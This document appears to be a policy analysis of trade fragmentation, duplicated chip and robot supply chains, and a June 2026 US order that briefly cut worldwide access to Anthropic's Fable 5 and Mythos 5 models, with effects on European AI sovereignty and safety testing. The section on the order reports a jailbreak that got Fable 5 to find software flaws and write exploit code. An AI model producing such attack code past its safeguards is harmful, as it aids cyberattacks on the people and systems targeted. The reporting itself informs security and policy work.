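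Some of this trade now reaches the United States through other countries. In a chapter of Aiyar, Presbitero and Ruta's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation* (2023), the economist Caroline Freund and three co-authors used American import records for 2017 to 2022 to compare goods covered by the early tariffs with goods that were not. Both groups went through the same pandemic and exchange-rate swings, so the difference between them is fairly good evidence of the tariffs' effect. China's exports of the tariffed goods to the United States grew much more slowly than other countries' exports did. The countries that replaced China were mostly large developing ones with close ties to its supply chain, and those ties mattered most in strategic industries. They found no consistent sign of production returning to the United States.

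Customs records cannot show how much of the value of these replacement imports comes from China. If a Vietnamese factory ships a $100 motor containing $60 of Chinese parts, the records list $100 of imports from Vietnam. Economists can instead trace where each part of the value was created. *An Alternative Approach to Interpreting Bilateral Trade Balances* applies this method to recent data and finds that important channels of US–China trade run through Mexico and Vietnam, where tariffs on direct Chinese imports do not apply.

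Estimates of how many Chinese goods reach America through other countries vary with the estimator's interests. In *Washington's $70 Billion in Lost Protection*, the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, puts the cost to Washington at $70 billion. The coalition calls its figures upper bounds. It also concedes that when Chinese exports to a region and that region's exports to America rise together, this does not prove that the same goods passed through, since factories in a country such as Vietnam may simply have grown. For a buyer worried about a cut-off, the origin of the parts matters more than the country on the label. If Beijing withholds magnets, the supply of Vietnamese motors that use them stops, just as the supply of Chinese motors would.

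*Playing with Blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that American imports from China fell by 40% relative to American GDP between 2015 and 2023, while European Union imports from China rose by 24% relative to EU GDP. It sorted 187 countries by whether trade with the United States and China had become easier or harder relative to other trade. Of these, 43 had moved towards the United States, 46 towards China and 98 towards neither. Over the same period, world trade kept pace with world output.

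Another IMF study, by Gita Gopinath and colleagues, found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between the American-leaning and Chinese-leaning groups of countries fell about 12% more than trade within them. Investment projects fell about 20% more, according to Air Freight News' *US-China tensions fragmenting trade and investment, IMF finds*.

Total world trade can hold steady even as supply chains get longer. A part shipped from China to the United States through Vietnam crosses two borders instead of one, so trade statistics count its value twice. Steady world trade is therefore weak evidence that rerouting has added no cost.

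McKinsey Global Institute's *Geopolitics and the geometry of global trade* (2026) estimates that the shift away from direct US–China trade exceeded $165 billion in 2025. Yet it also reports that American imports and Chinese exports both reached new highs, and that exports of chips and data-centre equipment made up a third of the growth in world trade. Taiwan, South Korea and parts of Southeast Asia supplied most of this equipment. So far AI has done more than any other industry to expand trade, even though it is the one in which governments talk most about self-reliance.

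Robot supply chains also remain connected across borders. In June 2026 Nvidia released a reference design for a humanoid that uses Nvidia's computers and models but a body from China's Unitree, according to China Daily's *Global robot supply chains remain deeply interwoven* (2026). The article also describes a $399 robot duck that a French company developed and a Chinese factory makes, with a Chinese chip, for a team belonging to the American platform Hugging Face. Nvidia's choice of a Chinese body is still evidence of these ties, although China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in this message and the design came a month before the American ban on new foreign robots.

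Chipmaking equipment fits the critics' claim much better, because Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly at home while their foreign rivals' sales there shrink. For ordinary goods, the main change is that trade has been rerouted, while supply chains have been duplicated most where governments have blocked a purchase altogether.

### What duplication does to unit costs

In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative output doubles, because workers and engineers learn from every batch. This is the learning curve. If the cost falls by a share *r* at each doubling, the cost after a total output of *Q* units is

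*C*(*Q*) = *C*₁ × (1 − *r*)^(log₂ *Q*)

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit and log₂ *Q* counts the doublings since then.

Suppose *r* is 20%. A world market that splits into two equal closed parts leaves each part with half the output, one doubling fewer, so its unit cost is 1/0.8 of what it would have been, or 25% higher. Four equal parts lose two doublings each, and their costs are 1/0.8², or 56%, higher. The 20% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

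| Closed markets of equal size | Extra unit cost if learning is 10% | If learning is 20% | If learning is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 25% | 43% |
| 4 | 23% | 56% | 104% |
| 8 | 37% | 95% | 192% |

Real markets differ in size. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. If the world had always been split that way between China and everyone else, a 20% learning rate would make Chinese robots 19% more expensive than in a single world market, and everyone else's 33% more expensive. Germany, with about 4% of installations, would pay nearly three times as much if it made all its robots alone.

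These figures overstate the cost of a split that happens today, because each bloc would start with existing knowledge. Suppose each keeps everything the industry has learned, and an undivided industry would have quadrupled its cumulative output. Two equal blocs that split now would each reach 2.5 times today's total instead of four times, and their costs would be 16% higher, not 25%. With four equal blocs, costs would be 30% higher, not 56%.

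Knowledge also keeps crossing borders after trade stops, through published research, engineers who change jobs and machines that rivals take apart. If half of what each bloc learns reaches the other, the long-run penalty for a split into two blocs falls from 25% to about 10%. Chipmaking knowledge probably spreads less than that. Kevin Allison of the Washington think tank CEPA points out that often only experienced teams know how to run an advanced production line, and they spend months on site installing machines and fixing faults. TSMC can transfer that skill to Arizona by sending its own people, but a government that wants a domestic rival has to build it up again.

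The cost of splitting a market also depends on how large a factory must be to produce efficiently. If the most efficient plant for a part supplies 5% of world demand, two equal blocs can each support ten such plants, and splitting the market wastes little. Batteries, frames and ordinary motors are probably closest to this case. A machine like ASML's extreme ultraviolet scanner is at the other extreme, because the world has only ever supported one maker.

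Duplication can save buyers money despite the higher production costs that the learning curve predicts, because competition can lower prices. Suppose a sole supplier makes a gear for $100 and sells it for $160. A newcomer that makes it for $125 could win business by charging $150, and the old supplier would have to lower its price. China's cheap harmonic drives worked roughly like this. Prices fall in this way only if the newcomer can sell where the old supplier sells. In two closed markets with one supplier each, customers would bear the higher costs and have nobody else to buy from.

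### What the trade models estimate

Economists estimate the cost for whole economies with models fitted to tables of what each industry in each country buys from the others. They raise the barriers between some countries in the model, let prices and trade adjust, and compare the result with the starting point. None of the models here isolates AI or robotics, so their results are most useful for comparing policies.

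*The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024), an IMF study, models both relocation and trade among friends. In the relocation case, China and the mostly rich members of the OECD return to the lower reliance on foreign suppliers they had in 2000. For most goods, this means moving three percentage points of all purchases from foreign to domestic suppliers. In the friends case, China and the OECD countries buy less from each other and more from third parties. The OECD's review of supply-chain resilience (OECD, 2025) uses the organisation's own model to test a general shift to domestic sourcing.

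*Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model*, by Serfaty and Stumpner (2026) of the Banque de France, splits the world into a Western bloc, an Eastern bloc and a neutral group that trades freely with both. In a chapter of the 2023 collection, Beata Javorcik and colleagues divided countries by a United Nations vote on the war in Ukraine, with no neutral group, and assumed that trade between the sides was nearly impossible.

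| Study | What changes | Long-run effect on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | Relocation to home suppliers | GDP down 4.5% |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | Trade among friends, through regulatory barriers | GDP down 1.8% |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | Trade among friends, through taxes on rivals and subsidies for others | GDP down 0.4% |
| OECD | Relocation to home suppliers | GDP down more than 5%, trade down more than 18% |
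| Javorcik's team, in Aiyar and colleagues | Near-total break between two blocs, no neutrals | GDP down by up to 4.6% |
| Serfaty and Stumpner | Trade between blocs costs 20% more, neutrals trade freely | Welfare down 0.5% |
| Serfaty and Stumpner | Complete break between blocs, neutrals trade freely | Consumption down 0.8% |

The two estimates for a near-total break differ almost sixfold, and neutral countries explain part of the gap. Goods and factories can move to places like Vietnam and Mexico, which gain slightly in the Banque de France model. When Serfaty and Stumpner removed the neutral group and raised the barriers, the loss grew to a quarter of the world's gains from trade, which they put at 8.6%, so the loss would be about 2%. Much of the remaining gap must come from other assumptions, such as how easily factories can replace one country's parts with another's.

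The range of estimates widens further when models include technology. In their work for the World Trade Organization, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers assumed that firms learn from the foreign goods they buy, so a country that loses access to advanced imports also learns more slowly. In their model, dividing the world by United Nations votes reduced welfare by as much as 15% in some regions, with India and the smaller Eastern countries worst hit. VoxEU's *The economic costs of fragmentation* reports IMF estimates that trade fragmentation alone would reduce world output by 0.2% to 7%, and that losses could reach 8% to 12% in some countries if technology splits as well. The higher estimates deserve more attention for AI, because much of a country's benefit from a frontier chip or model is the chance to learn from it.

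The type of trade barrier matters almost as much as its height. A tariff raises money that the government can return to its citizens, while a ban or a slow licence does not. Serfaty and Stumpner found a world loss of 0.2% with tariffs and 0.5% with other barriers of the same size. By that reasoning, the bans on new foreign robots and China's magnet licences are the more costly type. Tariffs still raise costs for the industries that buy the goods. Allison cites an estimate that chips make up about 60% of the cost of a server farm, so a 25% chip tariff with no exemptions would add about 15% to the total.

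Averages can hide the inputs that matter most for chips and robots. In *The Costs of Geoeconomic Fragmentation*, Bolhuis, Chen and Kett (2023) criticise models that treat gold and natural gas as perfect substitutes. They model 136 commodities separately across 145 countries, because a few countries often produce nearly all of one mineral. In their scenario of a severe split, low-income countries that depend on commodities lose 4.3% of output. The same method would suit germanium and rare earths, but a shortage of either will barely change a national total unless the model also includes the factories that stop without them.

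Bonadio and colleagues estimated that changes in trade barriers up to 2023 had raised real income by 0.4% to 0.6% in the median country, because barriers fell inside the blocs while rising between them. However, they set the overall level of trade costs to match the steady ratio of world trade to output, so much of the result follows from that ratio. They also left out economies of scale, so their estimate excludes the learning-curve loss. In a later summary, *Decoupling without de-globalisation*, Bonadio, Huo and colleagues warn that the barriers rising inside the blocs since 2025 may bring the true costs of fragmentation closer. Allies have much more trade with one another to lose than the United States still has with China.

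The World Economic Forum estimates that fragmentation costs $213 billion to $307 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of world output, IT-Online reported in June 2026. The estimate covers finance as well as trade. It is based on the policies then in force, so it is naturally near the bottom of the range of estimates.

### Relocation compared with trade among friends

World GDP falls by 4.5% in the relocation scenario and 1.8% in the scenario of trade among friends, but relocation also moves more of the world's imports (13.3% versus 4.9%). The loss per percentage point of world imports moved is similar, at about 0.34% of world GDP for relocation and 0.37% for trade among friends.

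The case for allied supply depends on who bears the losses and how much it reduces dependence. China loses nearly the same under relocation as under trade among friends, a little under 7% of its GDP, or 1.2% of world GDP. All other countries together lose about 3.3% of world GDP under relocation and about 0.6% under trade among friends.

Relocation costs several times as much as trade among friends and reduces exposure to China much less. In goods that cross borders several times during production, relocation lowers the share of inputs that OECD countries buy abroad from 28% to 25%. If they cut all foreign suppliers equally, their purchases from China fall by only about a tenth. Trade among friends lowers China's share of their foreign purchases by five percentage points from somewhat over ten, a reduction of up to half.

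The cost varies among allies. If they put up regulatory barriers against their rival and trade more with each other, South Korea would lose close to 4% of GDP and the United States about 1%. If they instead tax the rival's goods and use the money to subsidise other foreign suppliers, most OECD countries would lose little and the United States would gain slightly. Cerdeiro and colleagues think the barriers are the more realistic assumption because they resemble current policy.

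Another part of the same study examines complete bans in single industries. It infers quality from American import records, assuming that if two countries charge the same price, the one that sells more has the better product. The typical Chinese semiconductor product scored about a third below its OECD equivalent. If each side banned the other's semiconductor products, the average quality available to China would fall by 5%, while the OECD countries would lose nothing. For environmental goods, China would lose 11% and the OECD countries 5%. For all goods, both sides would lose about 8%. The records end in 2018, and the method assumes that third countries can supply decent replacements, which is untrue of the best AI chips. American controls withhold those chips, so 5% is probably far too low for China's AI industry.

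### Whether home production is steadier

The OECD's 2025 review found that relocating supply chains would make output less stable in more than half of the economies it covered, although supporters often accept the higher cost of relocation and argue that it protects against shocks. Canada and Britain would lose more than 10% of GDP, India and China would lose least, and no country would gain, according to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*.

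Van Tongeren (2020), writing for the OECD on an earlier version of this exercise, explains why. A factory that buys and sells in many countries can pass part of a shock on to them. With fewer foreign suppliers and customers, the home market absorbs more of each shock, so prices and production swing more widely. Domestic industries also still need some imported materials. The working paper behind that exercise, *Efficiency and risks in global value chains in the context of COVID‑19*, found that relocation reduced exposure to shocks abroad, but that in most countries this gain was smaller than the loss from being less able to pass shocks on.

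Suppose four countries each make magnets, and each has a 5% chance a year of a disaster that shuts its plants, independently of the others. A country that relies only on its own plants has a 5% chance a year of losing its whole supply. A country that buys a quarter of its magnets from each has about a 19% chance of losing some of its supply, but only a 1.4% chance of losing half or more.

The reasoning fails if one government can deliberately stop most of the supply. Export bans do not hit suppliers independently, and because China dominates permanent magnets, buyers who think they have four suppliers may have one. The OECD's result is a good argument against bringing production home because of the pandemic, and it supports spreading purchases over several countries, but it does little to address the risk of an embargo. Cerdeiro and colleagues leave open whether trade among friendly countries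 lowers the risk enough to justify its cost.

Cutting trade could also change the risk of war. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) models the cost of a war between two countries as depending on how much they trade. That cost affects both the chance of war and the concessions a country makes to avoid it. Trading less with a rival leaves a country less exposed to an embargo, but it also leaves both sides with less to lose from fighting.

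### When duplication is worth paying for

Defenders of self-reliance can accept its higher costs as an insurance premium. Whether the premium is worth paying depends on how the price of an input compares with the value of the output that would stop without it.

Making magnets at home does well on this test. The unprepared magnet buyer described earlier has an expected loss of $1.8 billion a year. If it spends $1 billion a year on magnets and making them at home costs 56% more, the premium is $560 million a year, well below that loss. The same 56% premium on $100 billion of AI chips would come to $56 billion a year, to guard against a cut-off that would leave existing data centres running.

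Keeping a small reserve plant costs much less than splitting the market in half. Suppose a new plant takes 10% of a market that a single producer used to serve, and neither learns from the other. At a 20% learning rate, the original producer's unit costs rise by only 3%. The newcomer's are more than double the original level, but because its share is small, the average unit costs 14% more. With two equal closed markets, the average unit would cost 25% more. If the newcomer buys existing technology, as Japan's Rapidus does from IBM, the average increase would be less than 14%.

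Domestic capacity built as insurance can also grow beyond that purpose, because each new plant gains workers and suppliers who want protection. Participants at a Washington roundtable in June 2026 warned of a "sovereignty trap", in which countries spend a decade rebuilding cloud services and models that others already sell, and neglect what they do well. Their example was Europe, which is strong in robotics, telecoms and advanced manufacturing. In their summary of the discussion, *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons*, Kennedy, Botting and Kucik (2026) name coercive dependence and a scatter of small, incompatible systems as two dangers for democracies. They consider the second more urgent because coordination has no natural political supporters. The roundtable was private and its speakers anonymous, so this is only informed opinion, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for a country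 the size of Germany.

Whether a reserve plant stays affordable depends partly on whether the rules let it sell abroad. A gallium refinery in Louisiana that can also sell to Japan and Germany gains production experience from three countries' orders, which lowers its costs. If the three markets were equal in size and each government insisted on its own refinery, the metal would be about 42% more expensive in all three, assuming costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output.

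## When allies lost access to American AI models in June 2026

A factory can stockpile magnets in case it loses its supply, but nobody can stockpile an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers and that users reach over the internet. A government with authority over the developer can end access within hours, as the United States did in June 2026 for users in every allied country and, in effect, for its own citizens.

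### Eighteen days

On 9 June Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and the government learned of their report.

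Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

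Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

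The direct damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's earlier models or a rival's. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study by two University of Surrey researchers, reports that some businesses had already built the models into their work and stopped mid-task. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have done far more harm.

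### The security argument

The Commerce Department's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

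Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. It says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. It also says every other model it tested could write the same code, including one of its small, cheap ones, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The company then trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and the government lifted the order. This sequence is consistent with officials securing a needed repair or wanting a way out of an overreaction.

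The government's choice of target is harder to explain on security grounds alone, because it reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with comparable abilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. A foreign customer such as a Danish bank can follow its country's relations with the United States closely and still not foresee a cut-off, because the cause may be a dispute between the US government and one American company.

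### A new use of export law

The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company at once, without public consultation. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Applying one to an AI model was new, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that such a control could cover:

- The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Export law fits these best, but a customer who uses the model over the internet never receives them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the flaw.
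- Dangerous answers, such as working attack code. These arguably count as controlled technical information, but that would justify blocking only some answers.
- Any use of the running model from abroad. The June order went this far, and it had the weakest legal footing.

Under three advisory opinions that the Commerce Department issued between 2009 and 2014 and still has on its website, remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to do so. One of the two legal grounds in the letter was a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreigner worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the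 order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

### The three-tier rule and China's draft

The United States had tried to control frontier models once before, in a more orderly way. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips, capped the computing power that most other countries could import, and imposed a near-total ban on countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time. Allies in the middle tier objected strongly, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations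 took effect.

China published its own draft on 16 October 2026. It covers 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Advanced chips, and weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | All foreign access to two named models | Exports of 23 technologies, including the deployment of restricted models abroad |
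| Use over the internet | Outside the control on weights | Covered | Outside the draft |
| Open-weight models | Outside the control on weights | Not affected | Exempt if already public, with simpler licensing for open-source exports |
| Outcome | Rescinded after four months | Lifted after 18 days | Not yet final |

The 2025 rule gave allies a published ranking they could plan around, though many disliked their place in it. The June order set out no criteria and at first exempted no allies. Under the 2025 rule, a company in a middle-tier country could have used Fable 5 over the internet, but in June 2026 even a British company could not.

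China's draft is almost the reverse of the June order. A foreign company could keep using a Chinese model through a website or app, but a Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model on that company's own servers. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft would not affect models that are already public, but even a simplified licence would give Beijing a chance to hold back a future release.

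Washington may also start letting some countries use more capable models than others. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American systems. This had already happened in late June, when an American power company could be using Mythos 5 while its counterpart in Germany could use neither version.

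### How Europe reacted

European politicians treated the shutdown as proof that they could not rely on American models. The European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The French president, who was hosting the G7 summit that week, warned that governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight. An Austrian minister proposed moving Anthropic's headquarters to the EU, an idea that The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* dismisses as unrealistic.

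The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models that compete with Mythos. He would secure access through contracts, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company could not lawfully keep serving foreigners. The American government would have to guarantee access.

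The EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the declaration that brought the EU into Pax Silica. His main request there was guaranteed access to American chips and models, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. He did not get even an informal assurance. G7 leaders had discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but by October it had not given the Europeans that guarantee.

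Reiners nevertheless considers Europe's fears overblown. He thinks officials reacted in haste to the jailbreak with the only tool they had, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so at less cost to American companies. He is probably right about the motive, but customers lose access whether the order is clumsy or coercive. Motive does affect how long a cut-off lasts. American developers depend on foreign revenue, and the government had reason to fear for confidence in the whole industry, so both were under pressure to settle quickly.

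The Commission had presented its plans for technological sovereignty about a week before the shutdown, according to *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Kennedy and colleagues report that the package aims to speed up AI adoption in European industry, make better use of Europe's existing industrial strengths, and make supplies of critical technology more secure, above all chips. The proposed Chips Act 2.0 shares this last aim. One proposal would expand power capacity for AI from about 45 gigawatts to 60 within a decade. Another would set security requirements for public purchases of cloud computing, with the strictest tier covering only a small share of use, mostly in defence.

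These proposals are more modest than the speeches that followed the shutdown. Rules on cloud purchasing affect whose data centres store a ministry's files, but they would not have kept Fable 5 running for an ordinary European company. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission conceded in an action plan of 7 July that developers outside the EU produce most frontier AI and that access to it often depends on opaque processes.

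European companies have been slower to change course. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of the CNRS, France's national research centre, says most still put productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty, although concern is growing. So far the episode resembles the one in chipmaking tools, where a push for self-reliance followed an American restriction, but the market for AI models has barely begun to split.

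### What sovereign AI can achieve, layer by layer

A middle power, meaning a fairly rich country without a frontier AI developer, can buy several kinds of independence at very different prices. Most of the cost figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Layer | Rough cost | What it protects | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sensitive government work and essential services | Chips, and usually the models |
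| Adapting open-weight models | Under $10 million per model | National languages and specialised tasks | The next generation of models |
| Pooled regional computing | $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Research, and larger models than one small state could run | Chips |
| Training at the frontier | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, on top of the computers | Access to the best models | Chips and much of the expertise |

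#### Running models at home

Under this approach, a government uses its own computers to run a model that someone else trained. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI is therefore too small to train frontier models, but it has ample capacity to run existing ones for the health service or the police.

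Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, American in four cases out of five. According to the index, national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one American product to another. This understates their value, because an online service can vanish in an evening, while installed chips go on working for years.

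Spending much more money does not remove the dependence. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has American approval for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

#### Open-weight models

Domestic computing capacity is a much better fallback when a country has a good model to run on it. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer's government later decides. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and The Decoder describes adopting them as swapping one dependency for another, but the country would depend on China only for new versions.

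The British and American governments' testing bodies jointly measured how far one of these models, Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI, trailed the closed American ones at hacking, a skill that also helps defenders find their own weak points. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten tries, and the strongest American models finished it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so customers would normally see a narrower gap.

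Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. At about $40,000 for each current Nvidia chip, one installation would cost roughly $2.6 million, not including the building and electricity. A ministry could afford that, but a small hospital would have to share an installation.

Open models could also become unavailable. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep releasing them. In July there were reports that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open models, and a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a defence of open weights, arguing that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computers to run them, instead of relying on websites or cloud services that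 host them.

#### Pooled regional computing

The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and help build four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each. Five gigafactories together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, an American data centre with some 550,000. They would also cost more to run than American data centres, since industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in America.

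Pooling makes more sense for states that could not otherwise afford a large machine. But the partners must agree on whose work runs first, especially in a crisis that hits them all at once. They would still be buying their chips from abroad.

#### Training at the frontier

The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Developers in the United States and China made all fifty top-ranked models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says France's Mistral, Europe's strongest contender, has "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

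Training a model that trails the frontier is much cheaper, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months. A country willing to stay two years behind would need about an eighth of the computing power the leaders used, provided its engineers learned the new methods. The resulting national model would be useful, but it would compete with free Chinese models that may be less than two years behind. That weakens the case for training one, except as insurance against the end of open releases.

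#### Which layers are worth buying

If a country's companies and agencies lose $10 million for each day without frontier models, and an 18-day cut-off happens once every three years, the expected loss is $60 million a year. A domestic computing centre running an open-weight model that does two-thirds of the work would prevent $40 million of that loss. A $100 million centre that lasts five years costs $20 million a year before power and staff, so it could well pay for itself.

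A national frontier model would save the remaining $20 million a year but cost $1 billion or more per generation. If each cut-off lasted a whole year, the expected loss would rise to about $1.2 billion a year, and the part the fallback doesn't cover would rise to about $400 million. That is still too little to pay for a new frontier model every year. The result could change if the open-weight fallback fell much further behind, or if a cut-off came during a war, when worse tools would do more than financial harm.

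### The Galileo precedent

Allies have duplicated one another's technology before for this reason. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though a US ally, paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its GLONASS network, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances about a technology under one state's control are never fully credible, even between allies. They think the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models and answer to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

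Galileo is good evidence that allies will pay to duplicate a service they could lose, but weaker evidence that they can duplicate frontier AI. A navigation system accurate to within a few metres stays useful for decades, and Europe could catch up with GPS because the cost of matching it was not rising several-fold every year. A European frontier model would be out of date within about a year of its release.

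Galileo also did little to fragment the market. Ordinary phones now combine signals from several satellite systems, so a second supplier made navigation more reliable for everyone. The closest equivalent in AI is software that can switch between an American model and an open-weight one hosted domestically. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations keep two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, as well as a fallback of this kind. They also recommend regularly testing the switch for critical work.

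## How national self-reliance affects AI safety research

AI safety researchers can lose access to models as suddenly as banks and hospitals can. The US order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Critics of self-reliance expect more such losses as countries try to build AI alone. Safety research needs access to models, computing power, researchers, incident reports, and shared test methods and results. Two policies can reduce that access. A government may withhold its own technology from foreigners, as the United States did in June, or try to replace foreign technology with its own. Only the second is self-reliance, but the best-documented losses come from the first.

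### Access to models

Outside testers can learn a good deal by using a model as customers do, but public versions refuse many dangerous requests. To measure the most help a model could give an attacker, testers usually need a version without those safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. Early access also makes findings more useful, because the developer can still change the model before release. Companies grant both kinds of access voluntarily, and they are accountable to their own governments.

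Britain's AI safety research is unusually exposed to other countries' self-reliance policies because Britain has a large testing body but no major AI developer. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, receives models early under voluntary agreements. When Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI released its findings six days after the announcement.

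This arrangement partly broke down on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had it. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports.

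On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and the stated aim was to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was looser than the official suggested or American officials had already finished testing that model.

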